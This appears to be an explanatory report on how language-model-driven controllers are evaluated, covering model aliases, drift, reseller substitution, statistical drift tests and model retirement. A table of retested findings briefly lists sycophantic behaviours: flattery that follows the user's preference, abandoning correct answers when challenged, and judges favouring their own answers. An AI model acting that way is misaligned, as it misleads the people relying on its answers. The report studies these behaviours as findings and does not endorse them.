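# Simulated and live results for language-model-driven controllers: model versions, cached responses and what a simulation study can claim

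## What are simulated and live results for a language-model controller?

A language-model-driven controller uses a language model's output to select each action it takes in an environment. The environment may be a building, a robot's workspace, a road junction or a small business. Researchers test most of these controllers in simulators, where a bad decision does no physical damage, and a few companies now run them on real equipment. The result of either kind of test tends to be a single percentage.

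Two seemingly comparable success rates from November 2026 come from different settings, one simulated and one live. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with a simulated humanoid. An episode is one complete run of the controller from a starting state to an end. Two weeks earlier, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new robot model from Google DeepMind. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success.

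These results don't show that Google's system is better, or that robots do better in factories than in simulators. The simulated robot had ten tasks, including playing a melody on a toy piano, loading a dishwasher and watering plants, and every scored scene had a different room, lighting and layout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on the piano, the abacus and the conveyor, which accounts for 30 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes on the other seven tasks, and no model in the test finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Artificial Analysis also reports a second headline score for the same runs, 71.0 out of 100, which gives credit for partial progress.

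According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, the factory robot's only task was to take metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers, at plants in Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line. The 96% success rate could therefore mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000, and the second would be far better evidence. The factory test differed from the simulated one not only in its setting but also in its robot, its model and the way the two were connected.

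### The control loop

In an invented example, an office heating controller gets a setpoint (the thermostat's target temperature) from a hosted model every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and the user accesses it over a network without holding its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model).

At 07:15 on a cold Tuesday the sensors measure 18.2 °C indoors and 2.0 °C outdoors. The controller's software writes these readings into a template and sends the result to the model as a prompt:

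> You control the heating of an office. Time: Tuesday, 07:15. Indoor temperature: 18.2 °C. Outdoor temperature: 2.0 °C. Current setpoint: 17.0 °C. Staff are present from 08:00 to 18:00 and want 21 °C. Use as little energy as you can. Choose a setpoint between 16 and 23 °C for the next 15 minutes. Reply with two fields, "setpoint" and "reason".

A typical answer would be `{"setpoint": 21.0, "reason": "Staff arrive in 45 minutes and the room is 2.8 degrees too cold."}`. A parser, which is ordinary code, extracts the number 21.0, and more code checks that it is within the permitted range. If the answer were 210, or text with no number in it, the software would keep the old setpoint or query the model again. Since 21.0 is within range, the software sends it to the thermostat and the heating comes on. At 07:30 the sensors measure a slightly warmer room and the sequence repeats.

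Each answer alters the next prompt, which makes this a control problem rather than 96 separate questions. If the model had chosen 19 °C at 07:15, the room would have been cooler at 07:30, the prompt would have contained a different reading, and the rest of the day could have gone differently. A model that gives sensible answers to unconnected test prompts may therefore still control a building badly.

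*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025) describes a small-scale system similar to the office controller. OpenAI's GPT-4o regulated the temperature in a physical greenhouse about half a metre wide, which contained a 100-watt heater, fans and a living plant. The prompt gave the target, current and outside temperatures. The model returned a fan setting (on or off), a duty cycle for the heater (the share of the time it runs) and a short rationale.

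Robots need a longer prompt and stricter checks. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its prompt and checks in unusual detail. In that study, GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the model in the humanoid test, controlled two simulated arms. Each turn, it received three camera images, the positions of both arms and the number of steps left. The prompt also kept all earlier text from the episode, but only the images from the two latest turns. The model had to reply with exactly one command, either a movement target or a decision to give up. Ordinary software then checked the target. If the requested height was outside the allowed range, the model got an error message and tried again while the arms stayed still. If the target was acceptable, the software planned a path and moved the arms, and the next observation included the distance between the arm's intended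 and actual positions. Each episode could use at most 100 model calls.

### What exactly the test measures

A score from such a loop measures the model, prompt, parser, safety checks and serving configuration together. The serving configuration is everything between the weights and the user that can affect the answer: the provider, the endpoint (the network address that receives requests), the software, any filters, the default settings and the sampling settings, which control how random the model's choice of words is.

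The choice of model, and not just the action interface, strongly affects the success rate. With the same interface and the same processing of commands, Zhang and colleagues measured average success rates of 22.48% for GPT-6 Astra, 0.88% for GPT-5.5 and 1.92% for DeepSeek-Flash. DeepSeek-Flash was tested on a fifth as many episodes per task.

The other parts matter too. In a side experiment, the same team took 340 combinations of task and object layout and added one worked demonstration to the prompt. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in 78 of the 340 (22.9%) without a demonstration. It succeeded in 61 with a demonstration in images and arm positions, and in 44 (12.9%) with one in text. Success was lower with either kind of demonstration, although most engineers would expect one to help. The drop to 44 is larger than chance alone would usually produce in samples of that size. But the baseline episodes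 came from the main campaign while the demonstration episodes were new runs, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

The greenhouse results suggest the same thing, but less strongly. Rasheed and colleagues ran GPT-4o on its own, with a database of past operation, and with a predictive model on which it could try out settings before choosing. The average temperature error varied widely across these versions. Because the sensor was accurate only to half a degree, however, they declined to rank the language-model controllers against the conventional ones.

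Identifying the model is therefore necessary but far from sufficient, and even that takes some care. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports on tests by the robotics company XDOF in which models operated real two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 repetitions of each. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, averaged 41.2%. Attributing either result to just "Astra" would leave readers unable to tell which of these two very different controllers was meant.

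Providers of hosted models give each snapshot, a dated and fixed version of a model, its own name. They also offer aliases, which are general names that the provider can point to a different snapshot. If the office controller's code contains an alias, its January and March setpoints may come from different models even if nobody at the office has changed the code. An open-weight model has trained parameters that other people can download, store and run, so the office could keep the same file on its own computer indefinitely. Rasheed and colleagues name such a local model as a next step for the greenhouse, mainly to reduce its dependence on outside services.

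### Picking the actions or planning for another controller

Language models enter control loops at different levels, and a success rate means little unless the reader knows which level was tested. At one end, the model picks every action. Zhang and colleagues call this "LLM as policy" (in robotics, a policy turns observations into actions). Their definition requires that the language model not be fine-tuned for the job and that there be no other learned component between it and the robot, though ordinary geometry may still convert a target position into joint angles.

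At the other end, the language model plans and a separate system moves the machine. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the Mercedes-Benz robot, one model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the overall workflow while a second, Gemini Robotics 2.5, controlled the arms and hands. The second is a vision-language-action model, trained to turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. The 96% result is for the two models together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

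The simulated humanoid doesn't fit either description exactly. Artificial Analysis ran each language model in a coding-agent harness, software that lets a model write and run programs. The model practised each task in five episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes, starting from a copy of those files. Its 61 successes partly measure how well it programs and takes notes.

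It is unsettled whether a language model works better controlling a robot directly or working through existing controllers or preset motions. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they must drive a robot's joints, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. Those results suggest that the planner's role is more reliable, but Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a company blog post from Toloka, reports something close to the reverse for a real two-armed robot. When GPT-6 Astra acted directly on what the cameras showed, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for a classical control system. When it had to choose from a menu of preset motions, which were meant to simplify its work, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at the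 easier test. These experiments differ in too many ways to yield a rule, but they show how much one model's score can change on one robot when only the connection between them changes.

The office controller is only partly model-driven, because the model picks every setpoint but a conventional thermostat decides when the boiler fires. A good thermostat will compensate for some poor setpoints, so replacing it may change the controller's results even if the model stays the same.

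### Two meanings of "live"

The word "live" is ambiguous because it can describe the model calls or the environment. A live model call is a new query to the model during a run, whether the environment is simulated or real. Live deployment means running the controller in the real environment, where its actions have real consequences.

A controller can use a stored answer instead of calling the model live. A response cache stores model answers, which software looks up by the request that produced them. A replay reruns a recorded episode with stored answers in place of live calls. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of test.

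| | Simulated environment | Real environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Replay. Tests whether the surrounding software and the simulator produce the recorded result again. Adds no evidence about how the model behaves now. | Rarely workable. Tests at most how a fixed series of actions fares on real equipment. |
| Live model calls | Tests the current assembly against the simulator's version of the world. Examples: GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 of 100, GPT-6 Astra's 22.48%. | Live deployment. Tests the assembly, the equipment and the surroundings together. Examples: the 96% at Mercedes-Benz, XDOF's 41.2%, the greenhouse. |

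Stored answers work in a simulator because a simulator can return to exactly the same state. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra prepare fixed sequences of finger and hand positions for a simulated piano and refine them over many attempts. The keys stayed where they had been during practice, so the sequence for a two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" could be played back without adjustment, and it scored 0.920 on a scale where 1 is flawless.

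Stored answers can control a real environment only if its states repeat almost exactly or the differences between them don't matter. In a real office, the answer stored at 07:15 on Tuesday belongs to a prompt with readings of 18.2 °C indoors and 2.0 °C outdoors. Wednesday's readings will be slightly different, so the lookup will find no match. The software could round the readings until prompts began to recur, but it would then treat different situations as the same. It could also ignore the readings and send Tuesday's 96 setpoints to the thermostat in order, but the setpoints would then follow a fixed schedule instead of responding to conditions in the office.

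Most readers have the bottom right cell in mind when they ask whether a controller works. Mistakes there can do physical damage, whereas the worst outcome of a bad command in the simulator is a failed episode. When Zhang and colleagues moved GPT-6 Astra from the simulator to physical arms, they halted the trials because the model repeatedly issued unsafe commands. Some of these commands damaged the hardware, though nobody was hurt.

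Checking a result's reproducibility or its transfer corresponds roughly to moving from one cell of this table to another. Suppose a study simulates 30 winter days in the office, with 2,880 live model calls, and reports that the controller used 12% less heating energy than a fixed timetable. Reproducibility means getting that result again by running the same experiment. Transfer is how well a simulated result holds in live deployment, which here means how much of the 12% saving the real office would see.

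A result can be repeatable without being accurate about the real building, or the reverse. Replaying the 30 days from stored answers could give a 12% saving every time, even if the simulator left out the windows that staff open when they feel warm. New live calls might give 11% or 14%, because repeated runs of one model can differ, but the real office might still save about as much as the simulation suggested. If the landlord ran the controller for a whole winter and the saving showed up on the bill, that would be direct evidence about the building, but nobody could rerun that winter to check it.

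## What can change behind an unchanged model name?

Every request from the office controller contains a model name, and the provider decides which model that name refers to. The provider can move an alias to a new snapshot, redirect a retired name to another model, or keep the model and change the instructions, filters or settings around it. In most of these cases the request still works and the answer arrives in the expected format, so the office's records contain no sign of the change.

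### Aliases and redirected names

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists changes since 2024 to the models behind the aliases on the company's own hosted service. Between May 2024 and April 2026, DeepSeek pointed the name `deepseek-chat` at eleven models in turn. Two of the changes came on 22 and 29 September 2025, so a study that called `deepseek-chat` from 20 to 30 September would have used three different models.

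The models behind the newer names have changed too. The log gives only the date of the August 2026 update to `deepseek-v4-pro`, but TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Pro API Update Adds Responses API Support* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's documentation identified the new version as V4-Pro-0813.

| Date in 2026 | Name in the request | Model behind the name from that date |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | `deepseek-v4-flash` | V4 Flash, preview version |
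| 31 July | `deepseek-v4-flash` | V4-Flash-0731: same architecture and size, new post-training (the later training that shapes how a model answers) |
| 13 August | `deepseek-v4-pro` | V4-Pro-0813, replacing the preview |
| 10 September | `deepseek-v4-flash` | V4.1 Flash, from a new family of models |
| 17 October | `deepseek-flash` | V4.1-Flash-1017, replacing the September version |

An office that requested `deepseek-v4-flash` from June to the end of September would have used three models. Zhang and colleagues measured 1.92% for "DeepSeek-Flash" on simulated robot arms, but that label alone doesn't identify which snapshot they tested.

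Many users want these moves, because the new version is usually better. With the October update, for example, DeepSeek's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 31.2 to 42.3 without anyone having to edit code. But an experimenter needs the model to stay the same, because even an improvement can change a controller's results. In May 2024 DeepSeek reported that a new version behind `deepseek-chat` had raised the share of answers in readable JSON (the format of the office controller's replies) from 78% to 85% in internal tests. At those rates, the office's parser would fail on about 21 of the 96 daily answers before the update and about 14 after it. If the software keeps the old setpoint after each failure, the room's temperature could change even if the model chose the same setpoints as before.

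A provider that retires a model can let requests for it fail or redirect them to another model. Redirection keeps the heating controller working, but the office gets no error message when the model changes.

A provider may announce a model change and then cancel it, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro in September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company announced on 9 September that it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash until V4.1 Pro was ready. The next day, DeepSeek (2026) set the start for 04:00 UTC on 14 September and explained that the newer, cheaper model had done better in tests by several parties. On 11 September, in response to user demand, it decided to keep V4 Pro available at the same price. The change log records this reversal, but the 10 September announcement still says the redirect will happen. A researcher who read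 only that announcement would attribute later V4 Pro results to the wrong model.

The V4 Flash names were redirected, but the destination depended on the host. DeepSeek sent `deepseek-v4-flash` requests to V4.1 Flash. CloudBase, a cloud host that was also retiring V4 Flash, told customers it would automatically switch them to V4-Flash-0731 if they had not migrated by 27 September. By October, the same V4 Flash request could therefore reach models with different architectures at the two companies.

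OpenAI's model names can be just as ambiguous. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, count three dated versions of GPT-4o and note that the default version may change with each release. The greenhouse study names GPT-4o without specifying which dated version.

### How far behaviour has moved

La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2023) warned in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* that providers updated hosted models continuously and often replaced old ones, possibly with little notice. In the best-known measurement of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task, from mathematics to medical exam questions.

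The final version of "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" reports that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% in three months, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. GPT-4 improved on questions that require combining several facts, and GPT-3.5 declined. Both models made more formatting mistakes when they wrote code.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that the prime-number study partly measured changed behaviour, not lost ability, although many readers had taken its result as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The study's first version used only prime numbers, so a model that called every number prime would have scored 100% and one that called every number composite would have scored zero, although neither could tell the two apart. The final version added composite numbers, which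 removes the worst of the problem. But on an even mix, 51% is about what a model would score by guessing or by giving nearly the same answer every time. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, which they name as a common factor behind many of the changes.

For a controller, the objection affects the fix more than the outcome. If the parser can't find a number in the model's answer, the thermostat gets no new setpoint, whether the model has lost an ability or only started formatting its replies differently. If only the formatting has changed, a small change to the prompt or parser may restore the old performance.

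Random variation is unlikely to account for a fall of 33 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that, in the same study, Chen and colleagues put questions to the same version twice and got different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over several months and found that its scores changed in steps. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, its score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. The scores were stable in April and May, then shifted again between June and July. This timing is consistent with new versions being released on particular dates, but *ChatLog* inferred the updates from the scores and had no record of them from OpenAI.

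The problem has not gone away. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

### Changes around the model

A controller's answers can change even if the weights stay the same. Michaelov and colleagues describe a "credit assignment problem" in which users of a closed system can't tell whether its behaviour comes from the language model or from the parts around it. Those parts may include a hidden system prompt (the provider's instructions, placed before the user's), content filters, web search and the method for choosing each word. If a provider added a hidden instruction to favour saving energy, the office controller might choose lower setpoints from the same readings. Hidden prompts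 are most common in chat products. Programming interfaces give the user more control, but Michaelov and colleagues point out that providers generally don't disclose their method for choosing words there either.

A provider can also change the default reasoning effort, which controls how much text a model generates for itself before answering. In August 2026 DeepSeek introduced low, high and max levels for its V4 models, and a controller that doesn't specify one gets the default. Two names can also refer to the same model with different settings. In April 2026 `deepseek-chat` and `deepseek-reasoner` both led to V4 Flash, the first with its reasoning mode off and the second with it on.

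Even careful researchers can lose track of such settings. For *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, a study of simulated users, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 26,880 answers from each of eight hosted models. They did not set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, so each model used its provider's default. The stored records for one model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, show reasoning switched on, but the team's software switched it off by default. The team had not saved the software's launch options, so it could not tell whether reasoning was on for any given answer.

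Even if a request is correct, the provider may not deliver the reasoning effort the user paid for. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit this without a reference copy of the model.

### Resellers and other intermediaries

Many users reach a model through a cloud host, gateway or reseller, any of which can serve something other than the model named in the request. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe cost as the main motive. A host might replace the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with the 70-billion one, or quantize the requested model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. It might also reroute requests because a server is overloaded.

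In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) measured how common such differences were in summer 2024. They tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, all serving Llama models whose weights Meta had published. The answers from 11 endpoints differed detectably from those of Meta's weights. These included every Perplexity endpoint but none at Azure, Deepinfra or Together. Liang co-founded Together AI, but the team shared nothing with the companies before publication.

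A failed test doesn't prove that a host swapped in another model, because quantization, hidden watermarks or a badly implemented sampling setting could also cause a failure. Only two companies disclosed any optimisation that alters answers. Some differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three resellers of closed models. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both gave answers that differed from the official models' answers on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

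A change of intermediary can also look like a change in the model. Ren and colleagues lost their original access to six of their eight models and bought new access through other gateways. They did not attribute differences between the old and new results to model drift, because the serving configuration had also changed.

### What the interface reveals

A typical record of a call contains the requested model name, the time and the answer. Some providers also return a version string, which identifies the version that produced the answer. When Ren and colleagues probed their eight models, only GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 returned one. For the other six, the team could report only the requested names and access dates. None of the interfaces returned a checkpoint hash, a short code that is calculated from the model's weights and would change if they did.

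A version string is useful, but the provider itself reports it. The string may stay the same when a filter or hidden instruction changes, and a dishonest reseller can return any label.

Asking the model for its name is even less reliable. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models such questions 500 times each. The answers gave at most the model's family and developer. Direct questions about size or quantization succeeded less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim to be Llama usually made other models do so.

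### Tests for substitution and drift

Since the interface reveals so little, researchers compare the answers themselves. Gao and colleagues' test starts with about 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each from two sources, such as Meta's weights and a commercial endpoint. It measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). It then combines three averages:

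*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × *S*(reference, endpoint)

Each *S* is the average similarity between answers from the two sources in brackets. If both sources produce the same range of answers, the three averages are about equal and *D* is close to zero. *D* is larger when answers are more similar within a source than between sources.

To test whether *D* is larger than expected by chance, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate *D*, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which *D* is at least as large as the original. In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically detected a real difference about three times in four. It could also use answers to unrelated Wikipedia prompts to detect light fine-tuning on computer code.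 Each audit of a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar.

The office could use its own January answers as the reference and compare March's answers with them. This doesn't require published weights, so the method is suitable for closed models.

Cai and colleagues found that the test works much less well under some conditions. With smaller models, it detected 8-bit quantization less than 20% of the time, often barely more than its false-alarm rate of 5%. With larger models, it did no better than chance if the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the substitute. A provider that recognised the audit prompts could answer those with the genuine model and everything else with a cheaper one. False alarms are possible because the same model can give different answers on different serving software. In 100 queries with random sampling switched off, the outputs of hosted copies of two open-weight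 models never exactly matched those of the team's local copies.

Log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for possible next words, give a stronger signal because even small changes to the weights affect them. But the auditor needs a reference copy of the model, and the provider has to release the scores. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI provided scores for the top 20 words and Anthropic provided none. Special hardware could certify which software and weights are running. In the team's trial, this reduced throughput by less than 3% under heavy load. However, the provider has to cooperate, and the user has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

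Newer tests are also meant to identify the kind of change. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluates one such test on 16 models from ten families. The test checks for complete substitution and altered settings, and estimates the proportion of each model when a relay mixes two.

### One heating prompt in two months

The office can run a simpler check with one fixed prompt and no special software. The prompt should describe a borderline case, such as 16:45 with the room slightly too cool and the staff leaving at 18:00. The 07:15 prompt, with a cold room and staff about to arrive, would be a poor choice because the model would probably raise the setpoint almost every time in both months, which would hide a moderate change in its behaviour.

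Suppose the office sends the borderline prompt 100 times in January and 100 times in March. The model raises the setpoint 40 times in January and 55 times in March. A two-proportion test compares this gap of 0.15 with the gap that chance would typically produce. The overall share is 95 out of 200, or 0.475, so:

standard error = √(0.475 × 0.525 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.071

*z* = 0.15 / 0.071 ≈ 2.1, which gives *p* ≈ 0.03

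If the true chance of a raise had been the same in both months, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear in about 3% of such comparisons. This is moderate evidence that the system's response to this prompt changed. The size of the change is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that the 100 calls in each month are independent. If the office sent them all within one minute, they might share a temporary condition on the server, such as the other requests processed in the same batch. Spreading the calls over many days would reduce this risk. The office could also compare two sets of calls from January to see how much the answers vary within a month. If it checked 20 prompts instead of one, it should expect about one *p*-value below 0.05 even if nothing had changed.

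The test can't identify the cause. An alias may have moved to a new snapshot, or the provider may have changed a hidden instruction, a filter or the default temperature. A reseller may have started sending some requests elsewhere. A new version string or an entry in the provider's change log would point to an update, especially if daily samples shifted on the same date. If the office normally buys through a reseller, sending the same prompt directly to the provider would help show whether the reseller or the provider was responsible.

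A result without a significant difference would be only weak evidence that nothing had changed. If the count had risen from 40 to only 45, *p* would have been about 0.47, and the office would need roughly 1,500 calls a month to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. Even with a clear difference on one prompt, the office wouldn't know whether its heating had become better or worse. To find out, it would have to run whole simulated days with both versions, which is possible only while the provider still offers the old one.

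## What happens to a result when its model is withdrawn or replaced?

A provider can also stop offering a model. The models that Anthropic retired in 2026 had lasted between 12 and 25 months, judging by the dates in their names. A result measured on one of them is still a true record of that experiment. Nobody can repeat the experiment with live calls to the model, but stored responses may allow a replay. Anyone who wants to use the controller has to switch to another model, and the old result may not hold for it.

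### Planned retirements and sudden losses

Providers usually withdraw a model in two steps. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which lists the status of the company's Claude models, defines a deprecated model as one that still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. After that date the model is retired and requests for it fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

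On 30 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. That is about sixty days' notice, which is short compared with a heating season. If the office had begun a six-month live trial with that model on 1 October, every request would have returned an error after the first two months. Software that keeps the old setpoint when it gets no usable answer would have left the thermostat at the last value the model had set, perhaps 17 °C, until somebody noticed that the office was cold.

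Retirement dates also depend on where the office buys access. Amazon Bedrock, for example, sets its own retirement schedule for Claude models. The cloud host DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice, although it may follow the schedules of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI for their models.

Some models have disappeared much faster. On 21 March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would end support within days for the programming interface to Codex, its code-writing model. *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (2023) had tested Codex that month, and its results for the model immediately became almost impossible to replicate.

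A government can also cut off access to a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed that such a narrow method justified a recall.

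The suspension was temporary. Anthropic's model list shows both models as active in December 2026, with retirement no earlier than 9 June 2027, but it doesn't give the date access returned. A simulation study half finished on 12 June would have had to stop without notice. Researchers who resumed it later under the same model name would need to check whether the safeguards or other parts of the serving configuration had changed.

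Slow publication adds to the problem. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examines 1,845 published studies comparing language models and finds that the models' median age was 474 days when the studies appeared online. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired 427 days after the date in its name, so a study of it published at that median age would have appeared too late for anyone to repeat. This happens often enough that *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) separately counts papers that appeared after their model's retirement.

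### How much published research is affected

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, audited 74,029 papers dated 2018 to 2026 from the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language-processing research. They removed the bibliographies and had an open-weight model, Gemma4-31B, list every model that each paper used. For closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, they then looked up the release, deprecation and shutdown dates on the companies' official pages. The model statuses are as of 24 June 2026.

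The team checked 425 of the extracted models against the text of 100 papers and found 94.6% of them correct. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, repeated the extraction for the whole corpus and agreed with Gemma in 96.7% of cases. The manual check started from models that Gemma had listed, so it provides little evidence about those Gemma missed. The second extraction helps detect these omissions, but both extractions could have missed the same models.

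Of the 74,029 papers, 20,575 used at least one closed model from the three companies. The audit found that:

- 14,723 of these papers (71.6%) used at least one version that the provider had since deprecated;
- 7,067 (34.3%) used at least one version that the provider had already shut down;
- in 1,348 (6.6%), every closed model from the three companies had been shut down.

The 34.3% includes papers that used several models, only one of which is gone, so it isn't the share of papers that are now impossible to check. The 6.6% is closer to the share whose closed-model experiments nobody can repeat at all.

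Only 14.0% of the 56,359 mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. For less specific mentions such as "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the retirement dates of the whole family, reasoning that providers typically discontinue entire model lines at once. They left out names like "ChatGPT" that they could not match to a dated version, so they consider their totals lower bounds.

The corpus is not a collection of control studies, and Dong and colleagues leave robotics to future work. A heating or robot controller that uses the same hosted models faces the same retirement dates, but the share of control papers affected could be higher or lower than in the corpus.

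Retirement is only one reason researchers can't repeat a study. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) started with 85 articles from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. OpenAI models were used in 69 of them, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. The team repeated each experiment up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study. It partly reproduced two of the five studies and could not reproduce the other three. Later summaries omit some of these counts. Dong and colleagues, for example, write that none of 85 studies could be fully reproduced, but Angermeir's team had been able to run only five.

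Deprecated models were an obstacle in at least four of the 18 studies. Incomplete files and problems with the versions of supporting software each affected six. Of the 85 articles, 35 provided no code or data, so they could not have been rerun even if OpenAI had kept every model. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, found similar gaps in code, documentation and version details across 640 papers.

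Some of the reruns gave very different numbers. One original study reported that GPT-4 translated programs from Python into other languages correctly 79.9% of the time. In 15 reruns, Angermeir and colleagues got a 95% range of 45.6% to 55.3%. The original study did not specify a version of GPT-4, so they chose the June 2023 snapshot. They also had to rebuild the software that runs the translated programs. The drop could therefore have come from the model, the rebuilt software or both, and the original study did not publish enough detail to determine which.

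### Is an old result a safe lower bound?

People often argue that losing a model doesn't matter much because newer ones are better. If so, an old success rate is a safe lower bound, and a controller that succeeded in 60% of episodes with last year's model should do at least as well with this year's. Some evidence supports this. On XDOF's two-armed robots, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged about twice the success rate of GPT-6 Astra.

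Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, examined more broadly whether old findings apply to new models. They retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line of the effect against the models' release dates and used it to estimate the effect on 30 September 2026. They expressed this estimate as a relative effect, where 1 means as strong as in the original paper and 0 means gone. They classified a finding as expired if its relative effect was 0.2 or less.

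A 2023 study found that 55% of the citations ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. If the effect is defined as the share of fake citations, the finding no longer holds once that share falls to 11%. Recent models rarely invent citations when given the same prompts.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; inventing citations; abandoning correct answers when challenged |
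| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Trouble with two-step questions; susceptibility to jailbreaks; AI judges preferring longer answers |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | AI judges favouring their own answers; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven choice of "random" numbers |

A finding can be out of date without being irreproducible. The 55% figure may have been correct for the ChatGPT of 2023, but it no longer applies to current models.

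Most of the expired findings are failures that newer models no longer make, so the study partly supports the reply. However, three effects grew stronger. A finding can expire because of the overall trend even if the effect remains strong in some models, and an office replaces its model with one particular successor, not the average of 20. The findings also mostly concern answers to questions, not long sequences of actions in which each action changes the next prompt.

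Newer versions have also done worse at some tasks. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* describes tests in which newer chatbots overgeneralised more than older ones when summarising research. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 became worse at following instructions between March and June 2023. This is more worrying for a controller, because it needs the model's answers in the right form.

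Comparisons between methods are especially hard to carry over to a replacement model, because the two scores can change by different amounts. A higher score doesn't guarantee that a method keeps its advantage. Angermeir and colleagues reran a study of a method for improving prompts that ask a model to summarise code. In the original study, the method beat a simpler baseline. With the GPT-3.5 Turbo version that was still available, it fell behind the baseline for Python and PHP and stayed only slightly ahead for Java, although its Java score had risen from 16.96 to about 19.2.

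The office's 12% energy saving is a comparison of this kind. Suppose a newer model gives more weight to the staff's preference for 21 °C and starts heating earlier in the morning. The staff are warmer at 08:00, but the saving over the fixed timetable falls to 7%. Many people would call this a better controller, but the published 12% would overstate its saving.

### Why the old prompt and parser may not suit a new model

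Researchers usually develop a controller by trial and error with one model. They reword the prompt until the answers are sensible, then write a parser for the answers they have seen. The prompt and parser can therefore depend on undocumented patterns in that model's answers.

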